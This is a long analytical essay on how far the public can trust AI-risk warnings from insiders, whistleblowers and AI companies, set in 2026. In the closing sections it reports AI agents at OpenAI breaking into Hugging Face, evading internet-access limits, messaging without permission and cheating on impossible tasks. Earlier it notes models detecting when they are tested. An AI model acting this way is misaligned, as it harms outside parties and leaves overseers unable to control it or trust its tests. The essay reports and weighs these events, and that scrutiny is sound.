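Hubinger and Marks both wrote bluntly about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. They did so even though they stayed at Anthropic and so may have more to gain from its success than Coxon does. Hubinger admitted that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one, which would make poor advertising. Marks wrote that developers could nudge their systems towards better behaviour but could not robustly align them, and that the plan, so far as one existed, was to make AI good enough at alignment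 to train its own successors.

Neither man endorsed everything in Coxon's thread. Coxon had written that Anthropic was not acting responsibly, and Hubinger replied that he believed it was trying its best. Marks attributed the race to commercial incentives as well as to fear of less careful rivals. Hubinger's estimate also covers a longer period. Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, a little over four years away, while Hubinger gave a chance of more than 10 per cent over ten years. If a 10 per cent risk were spread evenly over those ten years, about four percentage points would fall before the end of 2030. Hubinger may not think the risk is spread evenly, but applying his figure to Coxon's date probably overstates what he said.

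Evidence from outside the two companies suggests that others share these beliefs. Nolan cites a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts, in which the typical respondent put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 per cent. When the question was specifically about such an outcome resulting from humanity losing control of advanced AI, the figure was 10 per cent. Losing control is only one way for AI to cause such a disaster, so the narrower question should have produced the lower figure. The numbers are evidently imprecise, but they show that many researchers took the risk seriously four years before Coxon resigned. Nolan also mentions a letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for tools to slow down automated AI development. Marks had signed a letter with the same purpose.

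All of this is good evidence that Coxon reported his colleagues' beliefs accurately. It is much weaker evidence that they are right.

### The complaint that he showed no documents

Some journalists accepted that Coxon was sincere but thought he had told the public too little. In *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, Forlini (2026) wrote that he had given no proof and no specific examples that regulators could act on. She wanted emails, screenshots, the names of projects that could be shut down, or an example of leaders ignoring signs of danger. She quoted the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, who accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News, who said Coxon was not blowing the whistle because he had not revealed any non-public information about the companies' practices.

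Krietzberg is nearly right. An official who read Coxon's thread would have found no breach to investigate, although news reports often call him a whistleblower. He did describe executives' private fears, which were not public, but he named nobody. His thread also raised a temporary ban, so Forlini overstated the case in writing that Coxon suggested no new legislation.

He may have had no document of the sort she wanted. If he never saw Anthropic compromise safety, he would have no email showing it doing so. But he could have supported some of his other claims. He told Axios that existing models often detect when someone is testing them, calling this "just a daily fact" of the work. Dated examples would have let outside experts judge how often this happens and whether it makes the companies' safety tests less reliable. Confidentiality rules might have prevented him from publishing the examples,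 but he could still have told a regulator what to ask for.

Forlini credits him for forfeiting the shares and thinks his vagueness may make it easier for other researchers to speak, since they won't feel they have to prove everything. If those researchers are equally vague, though, officials will have more reason to think insiders are worried but still no record to request.

### What happened after the resignation

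Lichtenberg (2026) observed in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that other people had given much the same warning before. Forlini suggests several reasons why this one spread much further, including Hubinger's quick agreement and public worry about jobs and data centres. She also mentions the recent attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's AI agents, which had given people a concrete example of AI doing something that would be a crime if a human did it. An incident that makes the danger seem more likely rightly makes the next warning more believable, even if the person giving it has no more evidence than earlier speakers.

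Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately answer the Associated Press's requests for comment. Senator Bernie Sanders said that he agreed with Coxon and would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On 5 October Coxon told the New York City Council that the companies were being "extremely reckless given the stakes", according to Jamaica Observer's *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower* (2026). In late September Senator Chuck Grassley tried to speed his bill to protect AI whistleblowers through the Senate, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He had introduced it more than a year before Coxon became publicly known, so his attempt to speed it up is not clear evidence that Coxon influenced him.

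Anthropic's share sale was the largest ever. Critics could conclude that alarming warnings don't harm the company, but it could equally mean that investors didn't believe Coxon, or believed him and bought shares anyway.

The day after the sale, Coxon told protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters that the company should refuse to pursue recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. He accused it of planning to start as early as 2027 and said this could lead to highly dangerous systems by the end of that year. The accusation about Anthropic's plans is easier to test than anything in his original thread. Internal planning documents could confirm or refute it now, and by the end of 2027 outsiders may be able to judge it from what Anthropic has done.

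### Daniel Kokotajlo and OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo spent two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, working mostly on forecasting, and announced his resignation in April 2024 on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. He feared that the company was neglecting safety in its hurry to build more powerful AI. In May he revealed that he had put his shares at risk by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. He said the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth, and news outlets put their value at $1.7 million to $2 million.

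The sacrifice was unusual because he had no particular accusation to make yet. He wrote that he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company but wasn't sure what he would want to say, whereas someone selling a story would be expected to have one ready. He also explained that he still couldn't say everything he knew, because refusing the new agreement didn't release him from the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

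On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising it, or even mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of publication. The next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested shares, and the company said in a later memo that it had never done so. Altman apologised for the agreements and said he had not known about the provision on shares. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had known about and approved it.

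Kokotajlo therefore seems to have kept the shares he had expected to lose. This doesn't weaken the evidence of his sincerity, because he made the choice when he thought it would cost him most of what his family owned.

OpenAI changed its policy within days, probably more because the evidence was in its own contracts than because of Kokotajlo's sacrifice. The company could hardly dispute their wording, and readers could judge the terms without deciding whether Kokotajlo was honest or understood AI. The contracts could not settle his broader claim, that OpenAI would not behave responsibly while building very capable AI, because it depended on judgement.

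In June he and twelve others published the Right to Warn letter, which asked companies to stop enforcing such agreements, create anonymous reporting processes, support open criticism, and not retaliate against staff who disclose risks. Eleven had worked for OpenAI and two for Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including four who still worked at OpenAI. The prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter. They were better placed than most people to judge the risks, but as outsiders they could not confirm what had happened inside the companies.

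OpenAI answered that it was proud of its safety record, agreed that "rigorous debate is crucial", and pointed to its anonymous hotline and a new safety committee. Google didn't respond to journalists. Daniel Ziegler, one of the signatories, replied that outsiders find it hard to tell how seriously OpenAI takes its commitments.

In July, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the agreements illegally discouraged people from talking to regulators. Nobody has disclosed whether the commission acted. OpenAI promised to drop the non-disparagement terms from its standard exit agreements and to release most former employees from them, and Anthropic made similar changes. More than 500 people may have signed OpenAI's agreements, according to an estimate in a LessWrong post, but only five have publicly confirmed that they were released.

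Two of the signatories, Ziegler and William Saunders, later joined Anthropic, which could raise the suspicion that they had wanted to damage a competitor. That suspicion doesn't fit Ziegler well, because he had left OpenAI in 2021, three years before the letter, and had worked for independent safety organisations. Neel Nanda signed while working at Google DeepMind and still leads a research team there, so a public warning doesn't always require a resignation.

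### David Robinson's criticism of OpenAI

In October 2026 David Robinson explained his departure in an Atlantic essay, *I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken*. According to The Indian Express, he had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for twelve launches of its most advanced models. He wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not being "nearly careful enough". He said OpenAI relies on releasing systems and strengthening safeguards when problems appear. He thought advanced AI needs the kind of precautions used in nuclear power and aviation.

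Critics doubted that Coxon, a pretraining researcher with a few months at Anthropic, could judge its safety work. That objection is harder to make against Robinson, who had a close view of how OpenAI prepared each release. He was also criticising a process he had helped to run, which doesn't flatter him. He is a better-placed witness than Coxon on whether the company takes enough care, but his experience gives him no special ability to predict how dangerous future systems will be.

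An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can "safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds back models when necessary. This doesn't contradict Robinson's description, because a company can pause after something has gone wrong and still release its next model too quickly.

Someone with access to OpenAI's records could examine the disagreement by comparing how many days each safety team had before each of the twelve launches, how many tests it finished, and how often its objections caused a delay. If the time for testing kept shrinking as the models became more capable, the records would support Robinson's complaint without relying on his word. The comparison wouldn't establish how much care is enough, which depends partly on how much risk people should accept.

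### The cases that AIWI collected

The AI Whistleblower Initiative looked for every known case of whistleblowing at leading AI and technology companies and found more than 70. By March 2026 it had published 22 that concerned AI safety or the leading AI companies. Six involve insiders who gave their names, and several of these six are about harm from existing products rather than the dangers of more powerful AI.

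| Insider | Concern | First step | What followed, according to AIWI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo and co-signatories (OpenAI, Google DeepMind) | Secrecy about AI risks | External | Changes to exit agreements |
| Frances Haugen (Facebook) | Algorithms that spread harmful content | External | Influence on EU and UK laws |
| Jack Poulson (Google) | A censored search engine for China | Internal | Google ended the project |
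| Timnit Gebru (Google) | Suppression of research on AI risks | Internal | Google pushed her out, then reorganised its AI ethics work |
| Lukasz Krupski (Tesla) | Unsafe products and working practices | Internal | A recall of 2 million vehicles; he won two legal cases but couldn't find work |
| Shane Jones (Microsoft) | Violent and sexualised AI images | Internal | Changes to safety features; he kept his job |

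In the newsletter announcing its collection of 22 cases, AIWI says that the named insiders tried internal channels first. The individual entries show this for only four of the six, and elsewhere AIWI says "most". The other two may also have complained to a manager without AIWI recording it.

Jones's complaint required less trust than most because it concerned a product already on the market. He said that Microsoft's image generator, Copilot Designer, could produce violent and sexualised pictures, and he eventually took this to the Federal Trade Commission and the Senate. A doubtful official could have tried the product without first investigating Jones's motives. Microsoft updated some of its safety features but never withdrew it, and OpenAI publicly acknowledged the issue. Outsiders can't check a warning this way when it concerns a model that the company hasn't released.

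AIWI reports that every named case had some effect on the company, but it counts increased public scrutiny as an effect, and a case that nobody had noticed would be unlikely to appear in the collection. In its case collection, AIWI credits Kokotajlo and the Right to Warn letter with significantly influencing California's SB 53, but in its newsletter it says that the direct link to policy is unknown. AIWI asked the whistleblowers to review their own entries but did not contact the companies, so an employer with a different explanation for a dismissal had no chance to give it.

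The other sixteen cases date from March 2025 to February 2026 and reached the public through journalists whose sources stayed anonymous. Six concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. Because the sources are unnamed, any other material the journalists obtained matters more.

In one case, a 200-page internal Meta document permitted the company's chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. After journalists published its contents, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies and the Senate opened an investigation. Neither the attorneys general nor the Senate needed to know who had leaked it.

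In another case, more than 30 current and former workers said that xAI's Grok had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request. Thirty people are harder to dismiss than one, although they could have influenced one another. Investigators could also start from an outside record. According to AIWI, xAI filed no reports in 2024 with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American organisation that receives such reports, while other AI companies filed 67,000 related to AI. The comparison raises the question of how xAI looked for such material, but it doesn't prove that Grok produced any.

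Insiders at OpenAI said the company had cut the safety testing of its main models from months to days and had sometimes tested earlier versions than the ones it released. Only OpenAI's records could fully settle this. Insiders also reported that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff messages and documents, and used it to work out who could have seen information that appeared in the press. An employee at such a company could be identified even if she leaks anonymously.

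### Warnings that never become public cases

An engineer has no reason to call a journalist if their manager listens, stops the training run and fixes the monitoring, and the company has little reason to announce that it nearly made a mistake. Public cases therefore come mostly from people who were unhappy with the response they got, which helps explain why those who first raised their concerns internally usually say that internal channels failed them.

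Published cases of ignored warnings can look the same whether a company deals with most of its employees' concerns or very few. Suppose staff at one company raise 200 concerns in a year. Managers deal properly with 190 and ignore ten, and one of the ten people they ignored goes to the press. At a second company, managers ignore 190 of 200 concerns, but staff are so frightened that again only one goes to the press. Someone collecting published cases would find one ignored warning from each company.

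OpenAI's exit agreements show how a lack of public complaints can mislead. The agreements appear to have put departing employees' shares at risk since 2017, but almost nobody outside the company knew until 2024, because those who signed could not mention it. An outsider who saw few former employees criticising OpenAI then might have concluded that they had left satisfied. Some probably had, but outsiders could not tell which ones because of the agreements.

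Like Beri and Baker's thirty famous whistleblowers, AIWI's 22 cases leave out most false alarms, such as when an engineer learns within a day that she misread a chart.

Employees' warnings may have led to some of the actions that AI companies have already announced. OpenAI, for example, told reporters that it pauses training and holds back models when it needs to slow down. To find out whether internal objections prompted any of those decisions, an outsider would need the dates of both the objections and the pauses.

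## When an AI company is itself the one that warns

The public has more reason to be suspicious of a company that warns about AI than of an employee who resigns over it, because the company goes on selling what it calls dangerous. Critics usually suspect that the warning advertises the product's power, or that the company wants rules that would burden its rivals.

### The warning about GPT-2

OpenAI faced the first of these suspicions in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue text fairly convincingly. The company feared that people would use it to produce spam and fake news, so it released only a version about a twelfth of the full size. Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

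OpenAI lost little by the delay, because it had no product to sell yet and its caution attracted press coverage around the world. A purely commercial company might have done the same for the attention.

OpenAI probably overestimated the danger. The lack of visible misuse doesn't prove that the warning was foolish, because OpenAI staged the release to give other people time to prepare. But in August two recent graduates published their own reconstruction of the full model, and no wave of misuse followed that either.

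Critics still bring up the GPT-2 alarm. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the sceptical developer's blog Tech Trenches, puts it first in a list of the industry's alarms and points out that Dario Amodei, now chief executive of Anthropic, led the research team that built the model. A listener can reasonably hold the GPT-2 alarm against his judgement, but a program that only wrote text is a poor guide to the risks of systems that can break into computers.

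### The argument that warnings are advertising

After Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that such warnings are "criti-hype". This is Lee Vinsel's term for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it.

1. Investors value an AI company partly by how powerful they expect its technology to become.
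2. Anyone who believes that AI could wipe out humanity must also believe that it will be extremely powerful.
3. Warnings of extinction therefore help the company raise money, even when the people giving them are sincere.
4. A company will tolerate or encourage warnings that help it, so the public will hear them whether or not the danger is real.

Seymour doesn't doubt that Coxon and Evan Hubinger believe what they say, so proof of their sincerity would not answer his criticism. He adds that the danger gives the companies a reason to keep building, because they can say that less careful people would otherwise get there first. According to *Il panico fa crescere i guadagni* (2026), Internazionale's Italian summary of his article, he also argues, much as Emily Bender does, that such threats draw attention away from present harms.

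The economics blogger Noah Smith had already objected that fear is a terrible way to sell anything. In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026), he imagines a salesman whose microwave oven cooks perfectly but will leave the customer's family unable to work and may destroy the human race. This is a good reply if the companies are advertising to the public, but a weaker one if they are advertising to investors, who might pay a great deal for a share in something that frightens everyone else.

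Anthropic's prospectus is a better test, because the company wrote it for investors. It devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The length proves little, since shareholders are likely to sue a company that hides a risk from them. Jay Ritter, an expert on share sales, told CBS that companies going public commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

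The wording is more revealing. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and mostly tries to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. According to a Greek report, Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, the prospectus attributes the warning about humanity's survival to researchers and policymakers. If Anthropic thought that fear attracted investors, it would probably have stressed the danger in the prospectus more than anywhere else. That is evidence against the third step of Seymour's argument, although years of earlier warnings may already have convinced investors that the technology would be powerful.

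Seymour also disputes the danger itself. He argues that a language model has no goals of its own, and that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July did what their tools and loosened restrictions had set them up to do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, emphasises that nobody had asked the agents to attack those targets. Both descriptions could be accurate. A company whose computers are broken into has the same problem whether or not the program responsible had goals in Seymour's sense. This disagreement would remain even if no company had ever profited from alarm.

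### The argument that warnings are lobbying

In October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture and said the resulting state laws were hurting start-ups. His charge also depends on several premises.

1. Safety rules take a smaller share of a large company's revenue than of a small one's.
2. Anthropic is one of the largest AI developers and already does some of what it wants the law to require.
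3. Frightened lawmakers are more willing to pass such rules.
4. Anthropic would therefore gain by spreading fear even if the danger were slight.

To illustrate the first premise, suppose that complying with a law costs $50 million a year. A challenger with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 10 per cent of it on compliance. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to thezvi, so at that rate it would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its annual revenue.

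Amodei has made specific proposals that the critics can examine. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) suggested a federal law based on risk assessments, testing, outside evaluators working within each company, and limits on how fast the most advanced AI can develop. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build its successor. Anthropic had already begun waiting 14 days.

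Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, replied that regulating the few laboratories that can afford armies of lawyers would let them write the rules and keep others out. He also asked who would watch the regulator (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) makes a related complaint about Amodei's first essay. Karpf agrees that the commercial race is dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive offered a plan to slow everyone down.

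Amodei's defenders can point out that he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare companies that are not working on the most advanced AI, as Lawfare reports. California's SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed, reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a good answer to Sacks's claim about start-ups, since most of them build products on other companies' models. But a start-up that wants to compete with Anthropic directly would become subject to the rules just as it began to catch up.

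The waiting period is harder to explain as regulatory capture. It would hold back whichever company had the best model and give slower rivals time to catch up. A leading company that wanted only to protect its position would do better with a licence that was expensive to obtain but didn't limit its speed afterwards.

A company's private lobbying is better evidence of what it wants than its essays are. Tech Trenches describes a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting to Congress and that Politico reported on in October. Under the bill, only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to stop a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The bill would also have overridden state rules on several of the same subjects, including parts of SB 53, according to critics. An Anthropic policy official soon promised to revise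 that part. In his November essay, Amodei says federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

The draft doesn't closely match what Sacks described, since such a high threshold would rarely affect a rival. It looks more like an attempt to get one lenient national law instead of several stricter state laws, which would also serve Anthropic's interests. But a company trying to frighten Congress into strict rules would be unlikely to have drafted it.

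Other AI companies' support for Amodei doesn't corroborate his warning either, because the leading companies would also be expected to agree with one another if they were seeking regulatory capture. On the day Amodei published his second essay, for example, OpenAI's leaders proposed limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

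### Jensen Huang's objection

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, opposed Amodei's plan on different grounds. If AI experiments have become unsafe, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". He added that companies already face civil and criminal liability for what their agents do, and called Amodei's concerns a "distraction" (Tom's Hardware, *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*).

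Huang's point is roughly that slowing down is unnecessary if the experiments are safe and insufficient if they are unsafe. Some of Amodei's other critics agree that slowing down unsafe experiments isn't enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes, among others, Representative Greg Casar, who has proposed a ban on superintelligence with Senator Bernie Sanders.

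The dilemma leaves out the case in which nobody knows whether the experiments are safe. Slowing down then makes sense for the same reason that the unsure manager did best to order an inspection, as long as people use the time to investigate. Liability is a useful deterrent, but it works poorly against harm too large for the company to pay for.

Nvidia supplies most of the chips that AI companies use for training, so Huang has a financial interest in their continuing. A listener who discounts Amodei's warning because Anthropic might gain from new rules should discount Huang's reassurance for a similar reason. Huang's position also counts against the advertising argument, because if fear helped sell AI, it would help sell chips too, and Nvidia would have good reason to encourage it.

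### Whether the timing is suspicious

The blog Tech Trenches compares the dates of the industry's warnings with those of its product launches and share sales, and finds them close together. Amodei published his first essay on 12 September, ten days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. He published the second on 30 November, eleven days after the company's shares began trading. Tech Trenches admits that it can't prove anyone planned the timing.

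Anthropic has major events so often that most publication dates would look suspicious. Between the two essays it released models on 22 September and 9 November, published its prospectus on 26 October, and listed its shares on 19 November. Of the 80 days in that period, 69 fall within eleven days of at least one of these events, so an essay published on a random day would have had an 86 per cent chance of looking at least as well timed as Amodei's second one.

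Listeners can learn more from what the companies did, where a company that wanted only money would probably have acted differently.

### What OpenAI stopped doing

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had put a two-week pause on the training that prepares its latest models for release. In September it paused other work on its most capable models, after an agent in a training run got round the limits on its internet access. Later that month the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

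These decisions slowed OpenAI in a close race, and by shelving a finished model it also gave up whatever customers would have paid for it. But its agents had already broken into another company's systems, and after that even a purely commercial company would stop and look for the fault, if only because its lawyers insisted. Such a company might well also shelve a product that exceeded its instructions, since business customers wouldn't want one.

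The pauses are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's leaders fear catastrophe. They are better evidence that the models misbehave, because a company with no interest in safety would have paused only if the problem was real and expensive. A listener can accept this without trusting OpenAI's motives.

### What Anthropic delayed

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment. He said that no safety incident had caused the delay and that he would extend it if the work wasn't good enough by January. Anthropic also held back the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

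Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. More than 100 employees were also moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Rivals didn't wait, and Freedom Bunker notes that Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October. Smaller-scale research at Anthropic also continued, which would make up some of the lost time.

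Outsiders can only guess how much money the delay would cost. If the new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 10 per cent, getting that increase six weeks late would cost roughly $0.8 billion, based on third-quarter revenue of about $1.3 billion a week. For a company worth $1.5 trillion, a 0.05 per cent rise in the share price would make up for the loss. The shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches, though index funds also had to buy them that day. A loss of this size couldn't deter a company that expected to gain even slightly from looking responsible. If the delay let a rival take the lead for good, the company would lose much more, and the delay would be better evidence of its sincerity.

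Companies also have ordinary business reasons to protect a model from thieves. Anthropic had already told investors in October that it was delaying a new model by more than a month to do this. Tech Trenches treats the repetition as a publicity trick, but concedes that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so some delay probably happened. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule.

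An earlier delay was longer and seems to have set Anthropic back more. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably lost much of its several-month lead. A purely commercial company might also have hesitated to release a model that criminals could use, but four months is a long delay when competitors are close behind.

Anthropic's safety positions may also lose it political support. According to Newsbeast, citing Politico, Anthropic warns in the prospectus that these positions could lead to investigations, unfavourable treatment in government purchasing and visa problems for employees. The Pentagon had called Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its tools in some offensive operations. A company that spoke up only to sell more would probably avoid offending such a large customer. But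 the refusal was about how people use AI, so it is only indirect evidence of what Anthropic's leaders believe about extinction.

### The offer to let outsiders in

In his September essay, Amodei also committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access to the company. OpenAI soon promised the same. The expense is small for companies of this size, but they risk exposing trade secrets and losing control over bad news.

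A company that had exaggerated its caution would have more to lose from this offer than an honest one, so the offer is better evidence of sincerity than a delay that nobody can check. A purely commercial company might still make the offer if it expected the evaluators to find little or planned to restrict what they saw. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the companies have not given evaluators everything they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

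### Releases, share sales and the abandoned pledge

Anthropic kept releasing products while it called for restraint. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as part of staying at the frontier. A company acting for commercial reasons would have released the models, but so might one that feared AI and believed, as Amodei does, that careful developers need to stay in front to influence the others.

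The share sale fits both explanations too. It raised $81.3 billion, and Anthropic presented it to investors as a step towards reducing the dangers of AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The sale also brought in shareholders who may object when caution becomes expensive. OpenAI will face the same pressure once it lists its own shares.

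Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause development is harder to reconcile with its warnings. Under the policy it adopted in February 2026, it would no longer pause over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The company lost some of its reputation for caution but avoided what might have been a much larger loss from keeping the promise. One would expect this of a commercial company, because increased competition meant it had more to lose by keeping the promise.

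A sincere company could also have decided that pausing alone would leave the most advanced work to less careful people. Even so, the change makes Anthropic's later promises less informative. It was not the first such change. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, the company released Claude 4 Opus in May 2025 without meeting a 2023 commitment to define the next level of safeguards first. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that later versions had changed how the levels worked. Amodei now says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. Listeners have good reason to ask who would decide that, and whether the company could revise this promise too.

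How Anthropic divides its computing power may reveal more than any of these announcements. Wang and Soni report that Anthropic said about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety. If that share rose to 20 per cent and stayed there, and outsiders could confirm it, Anthropic would visibly be giving up some research on better products every week. A company that was only pretending to worry would find that much harder to keep up than a six-week delay.

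### What the polls measure

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults online over four days ending on 20 September 2026, shortly after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's first essay. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. Fifty-five per cent thought slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13 per cent thought it would be a bad thing. The margin of error was three percentage points.

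Many of these people evidently wanted what Amodei was asking for, and 69 per cent had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. But the companies didn't necessarily persuade them. "Serious harm" can mean lost jobs or fraud as easily as extinction, and someone may want a slowdown because they distrust the people in charge.

A CNBC and Generation Lab survey published in August asked 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 "who do you trust to act responsibly on AI?", according to *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026). Most said they didn't trust any of the nine executives listed. Distrust of Amodei was 75 per cent in TechRadar's *Young people increasingly don't trust AI* and 76 per cent in Financial Express' *70% young Americans distrust AI's biggest names*. Around 70 per cent distrusted Sam Altman of OpenAI, and only 35 per cent trusted Satya Nadella of Microsoft,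 the most trusted of the nine.

A young person who believed every word of Amodei's warning might still answer "don't trust" in this poll because they think it is irresponsible of him to keep building the technology. Some of the distrust could therefore come from people who found the warning convincing.

YouGov's daily question for Americans on 13 November was similarly ambiguous. It read, "How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?" (YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026)). Respondents might have been thinking about privacy, jobs or politics, and a person can consider an executive untrustworthy in general but believe a particular claim he makes, especially one that seems to hurt his business.

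Other surveys show distrust and worry growing together. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly fell from 31 per cent in 2025 to 27 per cent in 2026, while the share who think AI does more harm than good rose from 31 to 39 per cent. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30 to 20 per cent and the belief in harm rose from 36 to 47 per cent. If people had dismissed all the industry's warnings, they might have become less worried as their trust fell.

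Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026), a consultancy's press release, reports on a May survey of 1,566 registered voters, 68 per cent of whom were more concerned than excited about AI. Asked which of eight companies they trusted most to develop it responsibly, 59 per cent chose none or were unsure. The two figures add up to 127 per cent, so at least 27 per cent of the voters must have given both answers.

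In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the British campaigner Jones (2026) dismisses the AI companies' predictions as self-promotion and suspects the companies of seeking regulatory capture. He nevertheless calls the threat of AI attacks on infrastructure "very real", and complains that the exaggeration makes it harder to know when to be alarmed. A poll that recorded only his distrust of AI executives would not show which warnings he believes.

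## Checks by outside evaluators and auditors

If the engineer goes public, readers have her word against the company's. An outside evaluator can help them only if the engineer's claim is more specific than "this company is reckless". An evaluator should be able to check a claim like "monitoring was off for two days during the March training run" against a log.

The evaluator then needs the log and a way to check whether it is complete. Staff can say what other records exist, and access to the model helps if her warning is about how the model behaves. The evaluator should decide how to search the records before seeing any results, because someone with a year of records and no fixed method can usually pick days that support the warning or days that don't. The evaluator also has to be free to publish an answer the company dislikes, or the public will hear only the findings that suit the company.

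Readers still have to trust somebody. They should trust the evaluator over the engineer or the company if the evaluator has no stake in the dispute and explains its work well enough for others to find mistakes.

### Three outsiders at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, before it knew whose agents were responsible. Four days later, according to OpenAI, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials. The attacker's records matched the victim's, so nobody had to take an insider's word that the attack had happened.

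It was harder to establish what the agents had been trying to do. In updates to its first announcement, OpenAI said it was working with the security firm CrowdStrike, which it had retained to assist its lawyers. Experts hired in that way can be thorough, but the client usually decides what the public hears. OpenAI said it was also working with METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Those two groups would publish their own report.

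METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out its terms in unusual detail. Hjalmar Wijk, Ajeya Cotra and Ryan Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. They had agreed to answer seven questions about which models were involved, what instructions the models had, what the models did and why, whether they hid it, how they cooperated, and whether the test itself had contributed to their behavior.

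OpenAI requested the question about the test. It was a reasonable question, though the answer helps OpenAI a little. Perhaps 30 to 40 per cent of the test's targets were impossible to break into in the permitted way, and METR concluded that impossible tasks drove the agents to look for ways to cheat.

OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. This excluded May, when its agents first exchanged messages without permission, and 19 July, when agents broke further into OpenAI's own systems. The agreement ruled out questions about how the behaviour arose in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how it investigated the incident, and whether its planned fixes would help.

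### Testing whether the record was complete

The investigators started with about 80 transcripts, which record what an agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI soon added about 200 more. It had selected them by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators couldn't tell how much they were missing.

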